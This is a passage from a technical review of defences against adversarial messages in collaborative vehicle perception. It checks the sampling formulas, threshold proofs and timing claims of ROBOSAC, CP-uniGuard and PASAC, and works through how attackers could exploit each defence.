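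The 14-point gap looks even less like a weakness of IoU itself in their comparison with ROBOSAC, which also relies on IoU. They list ROBOSAC's AP under a PGD attack as 77.9 at the looser setting. That figure comes from a different fusion method, so it is not directly comparable with 66.5, but it shows that an IoU-based check can score much higher.

### A threshold that adjusts itself

A fixed threshold has to work both on a quiet road, where honest teammates add little, and at a busy junction, where they add a lot. In CP-uniGuard, Hu and colleagues let the vehicle adjust the threshold as it drives:

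1. **Store the score.** The vehicle keeps two lists of recent scores, called windows. One holds the scores of groups it accepted and the other those of groups it rejected. When a window is full, the oldest score drops out.
2. **Take a value from each window.** From the accepted scores it takes the (1 − α)-quantile, and from the rejected scores the β-quantile. With α and β both set to 0.05, 95% of accepted scores are at or below the first value, and 5% of rejected scores are at or below the second.
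3. **Find the midpoint.** The average of the two values is the provisional threshold.
4. **Move part of the way.** The vehicle moves its working threshold a set fraction of the distance towards the midpoint, so that one odd frame cannot change it much.

Suppose the working threshold is 0.50 and the two quantiles are 0.95 and 0.15, so their midpoint is 0.55. If the vehicle moves the threshold a tenth of the way to the midpoint, the new threshold is 0.505.

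Hu and colleagues claim in their Theorem 3 that this rule accepts at least 1 − α of clean groups and rejects at least 1 − β of contaminated ones. With both parameters at 0.05, both rates are at least 95%. The theorem assumes that scores within each window are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the clean window's value is higher than the contaminated window's.

The proof contains an error. It defines q_P as the (1 − α)-quantile of clean scores, so F_P(q_P), the share of clean scores at or below q_P, is 0.95. The proof instead sets F_P(q_P) equal to α, which is 0.05. With the correct value, the argument shows only that at least 5% of clean groups pass. The proof makes the same mistake for contaminated scores, replacing β with 1 − β, so the rule guarantees only that the vehicle rejects at least 5% of contaminated groups.

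An example contradicts the theorem as stated. If clean scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.0, and contaminated scores evenly between 0.3 and 0.4, a threshold of 0.45 separates them perfectly. The rule instead uses 0.975 from the clean scores and 0.305 from the contaminated ones to set the threshold at 0.64, so only 72% of clean groups pass.

The result can be far worse. If 94% of clean groups score 0.50, the other 6% score 0.95, and every contaminated group scores 0.30, the threshold is 0.625 and only 6% of clean groups pass.

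The rule uses the wrong end of each window. Protecting honest groups depends on how low clean scores can go, and stopping attacks depends on how high contaminated scores can go. Using the α-quantile of clean scores and the (1 − β)-quantile of contaminated scores would fix the proof, if the first value is higher than the second. In the evenly spread example, these values are 0.525 and 0.395, and their midpoint of 0.46 separates the groups perfectly.

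Even the repaired theorem would need correctly labeled windows, which the vehicle does not have. The vehicle sorts scores by its own decisions, so the score of an attack that passes goes into the accepted window, and the score of an honest group that fails goes into the rejected one. If the threshold starts at 0.8 and every honest group scores 0.75, the accepted window stays empty. The vehicle updates the threshold only when both windows hold a minimum number of scores, so the threshold would stay at 0.8 and the vehicle would keep rejecting honest groups.

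Hu and colleagues tested five starting values for the threshold. AP at IoU 0.5 stayed between 79.3 and 80.2 for starting values from 0.001 to 0.5, but fell to 76.7 at 0.8, which is consistent with the vehicle rejecting many honest groups at first. They also report that the threshold soon settles near 0.4 from different starting values, which their printed algorithm does not fully explain. At a threshold of 0.001, the vehicle rejects almost nothing, so the rejected window cannot fill and the threshold cannot move unless attacked groups score practically zero.

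An attacker that knows the recent scores could also exploit the updates to lower the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the attacker keeps its group's score at 0.52. If such scores make up at least 95% of the accepted window, the upper quantile falls to 0.52. With a lower quantile of 0.10 from the rejected window, the midpoint is 0.31, so the threshold drops and a more damaging message could pass. High scores from honest groups would prevent this if they made up more than 5% of the accepted window. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could stay just within the limit, and propose randomising the check or watching for teammates that stay close to the threshold for a long time.

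## How many draws are needed, and can a vehicle afford them?

Suppose the comparison never makes a mistake, so the vehicle accepts every clean subset (one with no attacker in it) and rejects every other. How many draws the vehicle needs then depends only on how often a random subset is clean. Li and colleagues calculate the number of draws with a formula from RANSAC.

### The chance of a clean subset

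Suppose a fifth of the teammates are attackers, the vehicle draws three at a time, and its budget is seven draws.

1. A randomly chosen teammate is honest with probability 1 − η, or 0.8.
2. All s teammates in a draw are honest with probability (1 − η)^s. For three teammates this is 0.8³, or 0.512.
3. The draw therefore includes at least one attacker with probability 1 − (1 − η)^s, or 0.488.
4. All N draws include an attacker with probability [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N. For seven draws this is about 0.007.
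5. At least one draw is clean with probability p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N, or about 0.993.

Usually the vehicle starts with a target for p, here 0.99, and needs to know the budget. Moving the 1 to the other side leaves 1 − p = [1 − (1 − η)^s]^N, and taking logarithms gives

N = ln(1 − p) / ln[1 − (1 − η)^s], rounded up.

If the available computing time fixes the budget instead, the same equation gives the largest group the vehicle can draw:

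s = ln[1 − (1 − p)^(1/N)] / ln(1 − η), rounded down.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a tenth of the teammates are attackers and the vehicle can make at most five draws. All five may fail at most 1% of the time, so each draw may fail with a probability of at most 0.01^(1/5), or 0.398, and must contain no attackers with a probability of at least 0.602. Groups of four meet this requirement, because 0.9⁴ is 0.656, but groups of five don't, because 0.9⁵ is 0.590.

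In the other example, a fifth of the teammates are attackers and each draw selects five collaborators. A draw is clean with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.328, so it fails with probability 0.672. Dividing ln 0.01 by ln 0.672 gives 11.6, so the vehicle must allow up to 12 draws to have a 99% chance of at least one clean draw.

In this second example, random sampling would find a clean subset after about three draws on average (1 / 0.328). The budget is larger because an unlucky run can take more draws. Accepting a 90% chance of finding a clean subset instead of 99% would halve the budget to six draws.

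### How fast the number grows

The table shows the budget that the formula gives for a 99% chance of a clean subset.

| Teammates per draw | 10% attackers | 20% attackers | 40% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 57 |
| 10 | 11 | 41 | 760 |
| 20 | 36 | 398 | about 126,000 |

The number of draws needed grows exponentially with group size. Once groups are large, each additional teammate multiplies that number by about 1 / (1 − η), which is 1.25 with 20% attackers and 1.67 with 40%. Doubling the computing power therefore allows about three more teammates in the group at 20% and fewer than one and a half at 40%.

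A vehicle may not need such large groups. In the scene Li and colleagues tested, the first three honest teammates added 14.5 points of AP at IoU 0.5, and two more added only 3.3. All the vehicles in that scene were near the same junction, so the later teammates probably added less than they would on a long stretch of road.

### Why the formula is too optimistic for small teams

The vehicle picks teammates without putting any back, so each honest pick lowers the chance that the next one is honest, but the formula uses 0.8 for every pick. With five teammates, one of them an attacker, a group of four is clean with probability 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/5, while the formula gives 0.41. Counting groups gives the same 1/5, because only one of the five possible groups of four leaves out the attacker.

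RANSAC has the same error. Schönberger, Larsson and Pollefeys (2025), in *Fixing the RANSAC Stopping Criterion*, traced it to Fischler and Bolles's original paper and found it in most of the popular open-source software. They proved that the shortcut overestimates the chance of a clean sample unless the sample has one item or the data contain no outliers. The exact probability is the number of clean samples divided by the number of possible samples.

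The error is usually small when there is plenty of data. When Schönberger and colleagues fitted lines to 50 points, half of them good, the exact formula led to only 0.8% more trials. The error matters more with larger samples and fewer good points. For ellipses, which need five points per sample, the increase was 49.4% when 20 of 100 points were good. ROBOSAC's tests had five teammates to draw from and often used most of them.

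Li and colleagues tested their formula by letting the vehicle draw until a group passed, and counted a frame as a success if this took no more than N draws. They did not correct for small teams, so the table below shows what the exact probability predicts for their settings. It omits draws of a single teammate, for which the two formulas agree.

| Attackers among 5 | Teammates per draw | Budget N | Average draws, ROBOSAC formula | Average draws, exact | Average draws, measured | Success within N, exact | Success within N, measured |
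|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 1.95 | 2.50 | 2.31 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 2.44 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 87% | 89% |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 2.78 | 3.33 | 3.06 | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 4.63 | 10.00 | 10.36 | 86% | 86% |
| 3 | 2 | 27 | 6.25 | 10.00 | 8.29 | 94% | 97% |

ROBOSAC's formula gives a success rate of at least 99% for every row of the table. Li and colleagues measured 89% for four teammates with one attacker and 86% for three teammates with two attackers, close to the 87% and 86% predicted by the exact version of the formula. To reach 99%, the vehicle would need 21 draws instead of nine in the first case and 44 instead of 19 in the second. The table therefore confirms the exact version, although Li and colleagues treat it as confirming their own derivation because the vehicle mostly finds a group within the allotted draws.

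The measured average of 10.36 draws also shows that the comparison passed very few attacked groups under the attack tested. When two of the five teammates are attackers and each draw samples three, nine of the ten possible groups contain an attacker. If even a tenth of those had passed, the vehicle would have stopped after about five draws on average.

### When a bigger budget makes things worse

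Because Algorithm 1 uses the formula to choose the group size, the error means that a larger budget can lower the success rate. With one attacker among five teammates, a budget of seven draws gives groups of three, and the vehicle finds a group without the attacker in 97% of frames. A budget of nine gives groups of four, and the success rate falls to 87%.

With a budget of 12 draws, the formula gives groups of five. In a team of five, the only such group is the whole team, which includes the attacker, so every draw fails. The vehicle would use all 12 draws on each frame and then fall back on its own sensors. The second example above uses this setting, so it cannot work in the team that Li and colleagues used for their experiments.

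In a team of ten with two attackers, a random group of five contains no attackers with probability 0.22 instead of 0.33. The budget of 12 draws then succeeds 95% of the time, and the vehicle needs 19 draws for 99%. The correction barely changes the first example, where five draws of four teammates, with one attacker among ten, succeed 98.98% of the time.

To fix this, the vehicle can calculate the exact probability for each group size and choose the largest size that meets its target. This takes only a few multiplications, a negligible amount of computation compared with running the neural network. Like the original formula, it needs the right attacker ratio.

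### Drawing the same group twice

With one attacker and groups of four, the slowest frame took 19 draws. Only five such groups exist, so the vehicle must have redrawn groups it had already rejected. With three attackers and groups of two, one frame took 46 draws, although there are only ten possible groups. At 27 milliseconds for each fused output, this frame would have taken about 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 17 metres.

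If the vehicle kept a list of rejected groups and skipped them, it would find the only clean group of four after three draws on average and five at most. With groups of three and two attackers, the average would fall from ten draws to 5.5, and the maximum would be ten. With groups of three and one attacker, six of the ten groups are contaminated, so the budget of seven draws would guarantee a clean group instead of finding one 97% of the time.

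A team of five would need at most ten draws to find a clean group, if one exists, whatever the number of attackers and the group size. These limits assume that the comparison is always right. If it wrongly rejects a clean group, drawing that group again would rarely help, since the same messages would give the same output.

### Checking teammates one at a time

Checking five teammates individually takes six passes, including the final fusion. ROBOSAC needs five draws on average to also admit all four honest teammates. The average amount of computation is therefore similar, but individual checks never need more than six passes, while ROBOSAC must be allowed up to 21 draws for a 99% chance of success.

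In larger teams, the comparison depends on the target number of collaborators. The next table uses the exact probability for teams in which a fifth of the teammates are attackers. Each cell for random draws gives the average number of draws needed, followed by the number needed for a 99% chance of success.

| Teammates | Draws for 3 collaborators | Draws for half the team | Individual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
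| 10 | 2.1 / 8 | 4.5 / 19 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.0 / 7 | 23.1 / 104 | 20 |
| 40 | 2.0 / 7 | 610.5 / 2,810 | 40 |

If a vehicle wants only two or three collaborators, the number of random draws it needs hardly depends on the size of the team. This supports Li and colleagues' objection that individual checks do not scale. But if the vehicle wants half the team, the number of draws grows exponentially with team size. With ten teammates, a 99% chance of success already takes more random draws than individual checks, and with twenty, random draws are slower even on average. Individual checks would also find all the honest teammates instead of half the team.

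Hu and colleagues also call individual checks time-consuming, but in their own tests on small teams, checking agents one by one was about as fast as ROBOSAC or slightly faster. With five agents, finding the attacker took 1.62 seconds with ROBOSAC and 1.55 seconds one by one. With four agents the times were 1.42 and 1.34 seconds, and with three they were almost equal. These times are far longer than those Li and colleagues measured for each pass, so only the comparison between methods is useful. Hu and colleagues argue that avoiding individual checks saves time in larger networks, and propose a splitting method, PASAC, that needs no attacker ratio.

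Individual checks had a larger speed advantage in two other comparisons, both of which included MADE, a defence that tests teammates separately. In their work on the CP-Guard+ detector, Hu and colleagues measured median speeds of 56.9 frames per second for MADE and 20.8 for ROBOSAC. *GCP* (2025), which proposes a defence that also tracks objects over time, reports 55.8 frames per second for MADE and 27.1 for ROBOSAC under a PGD attack with two attackers. MADE was faster under all four attacks in that comparison.

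A possible reason is that individual checks do not depend on each other, so a graphics card can run them in parallel. ROBOSAC checks each group before determining whether another draw is needed. It could also run several draws at once, but it would then save less by stopping early.

### From draws to milliseconds

Processing a frame with n draws takes about 17 + 27n milliseconds at the speeds Li and colleagues measured on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. More draws take more computing time but no extra bandwidth, because the vehicle has already received every teammate's message.

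The dataset has five frames per second, so the vehicle has 200 milliseconds to process each frame. Li and colleagues say this allows up to seven draws, but seven draws and the ego-only pass take 206 milliseconds. The vehicle has time for only six draws unless it skips the ego-only pass or runs it in parallel.

They also tested the vehicle with a smaller budget. One of its five teammates was an attacker, and the vehicle drew three teammates at a time.

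| Budget | Time if the vehicle uses every draw | Success rate | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 draw | 44 ms | 0.45 | 69.8 | 67.4 |
| 3 draws | 98 ms | 0.77 | 74.8 | 73.2 |
| 5 draws | 152 ms | 0.96 | 76.6 | 74.1 |
| 7 draws | 206 ms | 1.00 | 77.3 | 74.7 |

A single draw fails more often than it succeeds, but it still improves AP at IoU 0.5 by 6.3 points over the ego vehicle's own sensors. An undefended vehicle had an AP of only 39.7. Going from one draw to three adds another five points, but going from five to seven adds less than one point, which could easily be chance in a single 100-frame scene.

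The exact probability predicts success rates of 0.40, 0.78, 0.92 and 0.97 for the four budgets, while ROBOSAC's formula predicts 0.51, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.99. The result for three draws, 0.77, clearly favours the exact probability. The results for the other budgets distinguish less clearly between the two predictions.

Vehicles usually have less time than this dataset allows. Sensors such as LiDAR typically deliver 10 to 20 frames per second, according to *GCP*. At 10 frames per second, the vehicle has 100 milliseconds per frame, enough for three draws with two milliseconds left for pairing the boxes, aligning the messages and all other processing. At 20 frames per second, there is time for only one draw.

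Three draws may still be useful. The vehicle goes without its teammates' data in about 22% of frames, but it draws afresh for each frame, so the chance of this happening in any given three consecutive frames is only about 1%. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame could often bridge a gap of one or two frames, but not for a pedestrian who first appears during the gap.

However, Algorithm 1 would not use this setting, because it would reduce the group to one teammate to reach a 99% chance of success with three draws. The table shows the results for each group size with three draws and one attacker among five, again using the exact probability. The last column is the group size multiplied by the success rate.

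| Teammates per draw | Frames with a clean subset | Average collaborators per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 94% | 1.87 |
| 3 | 78% | 2.35 |
| 4 | 49% | 1.95 |

Requiring a 99% success rate gives the vehicle fewer than half as many collaborators on average as drawing three at a time. The best choice depends on how much each additional collaborator adds and how much harm an occasional gap in collaboration does. With a budget of one or two draws, the group size from the formula rounds down to zero, so the vehicle would not collaborate. Li and colleagues avoided this in their budget tests by fixing the group size at three and accepting a lower success rate.

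Average speeds can also make slow frames hard to see. Li and colleagues report 14.2 frames per second for a dynamic team, with an average of 2.73 draws per frame. By their measured times, a frame with that many draws takes about 91 milliseconds, or 11 frames per second. The reported speed may be higher because they averaged the speeds of individual frames, which gives quick frames more weight. Averaging this way with the exact probabilities gives about 15 frames per second, close to the reported figure. Yet more than a fifth of those frames would need at least four draws and take longer than 100 milliseconds.

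For a vehicle with a fixed deadline, the slow frames matter more than the average. A faster graphics card or a smaller network would help, and later defences such as LUCIA, proposed by Wang and colleagues, are meant to have lower overhead. The timings also assume ordinary messages, but Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) showed in *CP-FREEZER* that a malicious message can increase the processing time.

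## What if the share of attackers is unknown or guessed wrongly?

Algorithm 1 uses the attacker ratio η only to decide how many teammates to draw at a time. A vehicle that assumes the wrong ratio draws groups that are too small or too large, but it still checks each group against its ego-only output in the same way.

### What a wrong guess costs

The table shows the group size that the formula gives for three budgets, with the usual 99% target.

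| Assumed attacker ratio | 5 draws | 7 draws | 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the formula rounds down, a small change in the assumed attacker ratio can end collaboration. With a budget of five draws, a vehicle that assumes 39% attackers draws one teammate at a time, while one that assumes 40% draws none. Algorithm 1 would not flag this as a failure, because with an empty group it compares the ego-only output with itself, finds perfect agreement and stops after the first draw.

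Overestimating the ratio makes the vehicle collaborate with fewer honest teammates than it could. Suppose it has five teammates, one of them an attacker, and a budget of seven draws. If it assumes the correct ratio, it works with three collaborators at a time. If it assumes two attackers, it works with only one, and if it assumes three, it works with none.

Underestimating the ratio makes clean groups rare. If the vehicle assumes one attacker when there are two, it draws three teammates at a time, and only one of the ten possible groups of three is clean. The chance of finding it in seven draws is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. In the other 48% of frames, the vehicle makes all seven draws, which takes 206 milliseconds, and then falls back on its own sensors. With three attackers, no clean group of three exists, so the vehicle always falls back.

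The next table shows both kinds of error for a budget of seven draws and a check that makes no mistakes. Each cell gives the share of frames in which the vehicle finds a clean group, followed by the average number of collaborators per frame.

| Attackers among 5 | Vehicle assumes 0.2 (groups of 3) | Vehicle assumes 0.4 (groups of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 3.00 | 100% / 1.00 |
| 1 | 97% / 2.92 | 100% / 1.00 |
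| 2 | 52% / 1.57 | 100% / 1.00 |
| 3 | 0% / 0 | 97% / 0.97 |
| 4 | 0% / 0 | 79% / 0.79 |

With two attackers, the vehicle has more collaborators on average under the wrong assumption than under the right one, because the 99% target makes the formula cautious. But the vehicle gets collaborators in only about half of its frames, and an average frame takes 158 milliseconds instead of 62.

A low guess wastes time and reduces collaboration, but it makes the vehicle less safe only if the check sometimes lets an attack through. Suppose each contaminated group has a 5% chance of passing. A vehicle facing two attackers then accepts a contaminated group in about 3% of frames if it draws one teammate at a time, and in about 21% if it draws three. Nine in ten groups of three contain an attacker, so the vehicle usually has to test several before it finds a clean one, and each contaminated group it tests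 gives the attack another chance to pass.

### The case against fixed settings

Wang and colleagues similarly argue in Appendix C of *From Threat to Trust* that guessing the attacker ratio too low in ROBOSAC may let attackers through, while guessing too high discards honest teammates. They add that an attacker can adapt to whatever method the vehicle uses to estimate the ratio. The appendix contains no measurements of these effects. In their experiments they gave ROBOSAC the true attacker ratio and a budget of ten draws, so a wrong guess cannot explain the failures they measured.

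Their boldest claim is that under realistic time limits, ROBOSAC would use no teammates as soon as a single attacker was suspected. This is true only for small teams. They allow 100 milliseconds for the whole process, which is enough for three draws at the speeds that Li and colleagues measured. With three draws and one attacker, the formula gives groups of two for ten teammates, one for five, and zero for four or fewer. Wang and colleagues tested ROBOSAC in scenes with at most five vehicles, and therefore at most four teammates, so the claim is correct for those tests.

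The appendix also helps clarify the unresolved meaning of ε. Wang and colleagues say that ROBOSAC compares boxes using the Jaccard index, the shared fraction described earlier. They treat the threshold as a minimum, so a higher value is stricter. The threshold tests also support this reading.

### Estimating the ratio by probing

Li and colleagues do offer a method for a vehicle that does not know the ratio. They call it aggressive-to-conservative probing, because the vehicle starts by trusting everyone and becomes more cautious when the check fails. With five teammates it works as follows:

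1. **Trust everyone.** The vehicle fuses the messages of all five teammates. If the result passes, it estimates that there are no attackers and stops.
2. **Shrink the group.** Otherwise it tries a random group of four, then three, two and one, until a group passes. These sizes correspond to attacker ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.
3. **Go back to larger groups.** If a group of three passes, there may be two attackers, or there may be one that happened to be in the group of four. The vehicle therefore tries new groups of four before it settles on an estimate.
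4. **Stop at a limit.** Each size has a maximum number of draws. The vehicle keeps the lowest ratio for which a group passed. If no group of any size passed, it concludes that every teammate is an attacker.

The sampling budget formula gives limits of 9, 19, 27 and 21 draws for groups of four, three, two and one, respectively. For the whole team, the formula requires the logarithm of zero, so a working program has to set that limit by hand. One draw is enough because there is only one such group.

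Li and colleagues ran the method ten times for each number of attackers. The last column of the table is the exact chance that the vehicle reaches the limit without drawing a clean group of the right size.

| Attackers among 5 | True ratio | Average estimate | Success rate | Average total draws | Chance of missing the true ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 8.2 | 13% |
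| 2 | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 20.5 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 37.9 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 59 | 1% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 77 | 0% |

The average estimates are within 0.02 of the true share, but each run's estimate is either correct or off by at least 0.2, because the possible estimates are 0.2 apart. The averages are consistent with nine correct runs and one in which the vehicle counted one attacker too many. The exact probabilities suggest that this overcount would happen in about one run in seven with one or two attackers. The limits, like ROBOSAC's budgets, are too low because the formula ignores the small size of the team.

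If the check is reliable, any error in the estimated share of attackers is always an overestimate, because the vehicle may fail to draw a clean group but never accepts a contaminated one.

The number of draws rises steeply with the number of attackers because the vehicle has to rule out every lower attacker ratio first. With four attackers, it makes 56 failed draws of two or more teammates, then needs about five more to find the one honest teammate. With five attackers, it uses all 77 draws allowed (1 + 9 + 19 + 27 + 21).

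Li and colleagues say that the vehicle can find the attacker ratio within the first few frames, using five draws per frame. With four attackers, the estimate reached its final value after 1.3 frames on average. But the vehicle cannot confirm that value until it has ruled out the lower ratios, which takes 59 draws, or 12 frames (2.4 seconds in this dataset). With five attackers, the estimate is correct from the start only because the algorithm starts at 1.0, and confirming it takes 16 frames.

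Many of these draws repeat groups the vehicle has already tried. Five teammates form only 31 different groups, so a vehicle that skipped repeats would need at most 31 draws and could not miss the true ratio by bad luck. Testing each teammate alone would take five draws and reveal the number of attackers.

### When the team changes or an attacker waits

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker ratio may vary in practice, but their probing algorithm has no rule for restarting after it finishes.

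Suppose the vehicle has five teammates, correctly estimates an attacker ratio of 0.2, and draws three teammates at a time, up to seven times per frame. If a second attacker joins, 4 of the 20 possible groups are clean, and the vehicle finds one in 79% of frames. If two honest teammates leave instead, the only possible group of three includes the attacker. Every draw then fails, and the vehicle gets no help from the two remaining honest teammates.

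A change during the probing causes a different problem, because the vehicle counts failed draws over several frames. By the time it rules out a ratio, some of those draws may have included vehicles that have since left.

An attacker can also cause a wrong estimate by sending one honest message during the first draw. That draw includes every teammate, and if it passes, the vehicle estimates that there are no attackers and stops probing. If the vehicle still checks every frame, it then draws the whole team each time, so once the attack begins, every draw fails and collaboration stops.

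Attackers can also do lasting harm with the opposite strategy, sending false messages during the probing and honest ones afterwards. If three attackers did this, the vehicle would estimate a ratio of 0.6, and with a budget of seven draws its group size would be zero. It would then test nobody, so it would have no evidence to correct the estimate, even after all three attackers had driven away.

A vehicle could guard against some of this by probing again after several failed frames, which would catch an estimate that had become too low. It could also occasionally test a larger group than its estimate allows, which would catch an estimate that had become too high. Both rules would take additional draws, and an attacker that knew the rules could time its behaviour around them. Wang and colleagues give the same two difficulties, changing teams and attackers that choose when to attack, as reasons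 to avoid methods that need the attacker ratio.

### Splitting the team instead of guessing

Hu and colleagues removed the ratio from the procedure. Their method, probability-agnostic sample consensus (PASAC), first appeared in CP-Guard, and they use it again in CP-uniGuard. It resembles the way a technician finds a faulty bulb in a chain by testing half of the chain at a time:

1. The vehicle splits its teammates at random into two groups of nearly equal size.
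2. It computes a fused output for each group and compares each with the ego-only output, using CCLoss as the matching score.
3. If a group passes, the vehicle admits all of its members.
4. If a group fails, the vehicle splits it in two and tests both parts. It excludes a teammate that fails alone.
5. The vehicle stops when it has enough collaborators or has no failed groups left to split.

At the T-junction, where teammate 4 is the attacker, the vehicle might first split its teammates into a group of three (1, 4 and 5) and a pair (2 and 3). The pair passes and the group of three fails. The vehicle then tests 1 and 4 together, which fails, and 5 alone, which passes. It then tests 1 and 4 separately, admits 1 and excludes 4. After six tests it has admitted all four honest teammates. If teammate 4 had been in the pair, four tests would have been enough.

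Hu and colleagues compared the number of tests with ROBOSAC's. The table adds the number needed to test each teammate alone.

| Attackers among 5 | ROBOSAC, average / maximum | PASAC, average / maximum | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.89 / 19 | 4.79 / 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 10.36 / 39 | 6.60 / 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 8.29 / 46 | 7.59 / 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.73 / 17 | 8.00 / 8 | 5 |
| Mean of the averages | 7.06 | 6.74 | 5 |

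A table in CP-uniGuard shows that with four attackers, PASAC averages 8.00 tests and ROBOSAC 4.73. This contradicts Hu and colleagues' statement in the paper that PASAC needs fewer tests at every attacker ratio. Overall, PASAC needs only 0.32 fewer tests, and nearly all of that lead comes from the case with two attackers. Its more convincing advantage is in the worst case, where it needs eight tests and ROBOSAC needs 46.

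The ROBOSAC figures match those Li and colleagues published in 2023 to the last decimal, so Hu and colleagues presumably copied them instead of running the method again. Hu and colleagues used the results for finding every honest teammate, which is ROBOSAC's slowest setting for each ratio. This makes the comparison fairer, because PASAC also finds every honest teammate. But in the same 2023 experiments, ROBOSAC needed only 2.31 draws on average to find three collaborators when the team had one attacker.

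ROBOSAC was also given the attacker ratio in this comparison. Estimating the ratio by probing would take another 8.2 to 59 draws for one to four attackers, though a stable team would need this only once. PASAC does not need this step and can start afresh on every frame, so it has no estimate to go out of date when the team changes.

The counts leave out a final fusion pass that PASAC usually needs. PASAC tends to admit collaborators in several separate groups and must then fuse them all, whereas ROBOSAC already has the fused output for the group it accepts. Including this pass raises PASAC's average to about 7.4, slightly above ROBOSAC's. Neither CP-Guard nor CP-uniGuard describes a check on the final output, so two attackers that each did too little damage to fail the check in separate groups could do more damage together.

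The PASAC averages of 4.8, 6.6, 7.6 and 8 match the values that simple counting gives for a check without errors. They therefore show how many tests the splitting takes, but not how reliably the check distinguishes clean groups from contaminated ones.

### When splitting saves work

The table gives the average number of tests for a team of 40, assuming that the check is perfect and that the vehicle keeps splitting the team until it has classified everyone. Testing teammates one at a time takes fewer tests than PASAC in every row except the first, where the two are almost equal. Hu and colleagues' claim that splitting saves tests in larger teams is true if attackers are rare.

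| Attackers among 40 | PASAC | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 40 |
| 2 | 17.9 | 40 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 40 |
| 8 | 44.1 | 40 |

Most of the team passes in large groups when there is one attacker, but when there are eight, nearly every large group contains an attacker, so the vehicle has to split many of the groups it tests into smaller ones.

Hu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of tests PASAC needs, 2m⌈log₂ n⌉ + (n − m), where n is the number of agents, m is the number of attackers, and the brackets mean rounding up. This limit is greater than n whenever a team of two or more contains an attacker, so it does not show that PASAC is faster than testing each agent individually. For 100 agents and ten attackers the limit is 230 tests, though PASAC needs far fewer in practice.

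PASAC looks much better if the vehicle stops after testing the first two groups. With one attacker among five teammates, one of those groups always has no attacker, so the vehicle gets two or three collaborators in every frame, 2.4 on average, and has their fused output. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured, the two tests take 71 milliseconds. ROBOSAC with three draws of three teammates takes up to 98 milliseconds, provides 2.35 collaborators on average, and finds no collaborators in 22% of frames. With two attackers, PASAC's advantage shrinks because the first split produces a group without attackers only 40% of the time.

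### How often PASAC makes a mistake

The splitting procedure relies on the check at every step. Hu and colleagues write α for the highest chance that a clean group fails and β for the highest chance that a contaminated group passes. Their Theorem 1 states that the probability of an error is at most

(α + β) × m × ⌈log₂ n⌉.

The reasoning is that the vehicle has m attackers to isolate, isolating each one takes at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ splits, and each test along the way may go wrong.

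They then say that if α + β is below 0.01, the error stays below about 2% for up to 100 agents, even with ten attackers. But the formula gives a limit of 70%, because the base-2 logarithm of 100 rounds up to 7, and 0.01 × 10 × 7 is 0.7. A 2% limit would require α + β to be below about 0.0003, or roughly one error in 3,500 tests.

Hu and colleagues claim only that α and β are each below 0.05 in practice. If both are close to 0.05, the formula gives an upper limit of 7 on the error probability in their example, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Even with one attacker among five teammates, the limit is 30%. The formula also wrongly gives an error probability of zero when there are no attackers, although an honest teammate can still fail the check.

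Suppose each contaminated group has a 5% chance of passing, independently of the others. With one attacker among five teammates, PASAC tests two or three contaminated groups before isolating the attacker, which gets in if any of those groups passes. The attacker's chance of getting in is about 12%, compared with 5% if the vehicle tests each teammate once, alone.

Honest teammates also benefit from this repetition. In a team without attackers, PASAC excludes an honest teammate only if it fails two or three tests in a row. If each test has a 5% chance of failing a clean group, an honest teammate has at most a 0.25% chance of being excluded, compared with 5% under individual tests. Splitting therefore protects collaboration but weakens security, so a vehicle that uses it needs a stricter threshold than one that tests its teammates individually.

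## How well does the check stop attacks that spoil many detections?

Random draws and splitting both depend on a check that can tell clean groups from contaminated ones. The main evidence that the check can do this for untargeted attacks is the test Li and colleagues published with the method in 2023. They used scene 8 of V2X-Sim, 100 frames covering 20 seconds of traffic at one junction. One of the ego vehicle's five teammates was an attacker, and the ego vehicle drew three teammates at a time and averaged their feature maps with its own.

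The attacker used either PGD, with 15 steps per message, or the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), with 30. C&W was designed to find the smallest change that makes the attack succeed, while PGD works within a fixed limit on the size of the change. The table includes two results for adversarial training on PGD messages.

| Defence and attack | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All five teammates honest | 81.8 | 79.6 |
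| ROBOSAC, PGD | 77.9 | 75.6 |
| Adversarial training, PGD | 75.6 | 73.0 |
| ROBOSAC, C&W | 74.5 | 71.1 |
| Ego vehicle alone | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| No defence, PGD | 44.2 | 43.7 |
| Adversarial training, C&W | 43.2 | 40.8 |

An undefended vehicle under attack scores 20 points lower than one that ignores its teammates. At the looser setting, collaborating with five honest teammates adds 17.7 points, and ROBOSAC keeps 13.8 of them under PGD. Most of the remaining loss comes from collaborating with fewer teammates. In another of the paper's tests, a vehicle with three honest teammates and no attacker scored 78.0, about the same as ROBOSAC under PGD.

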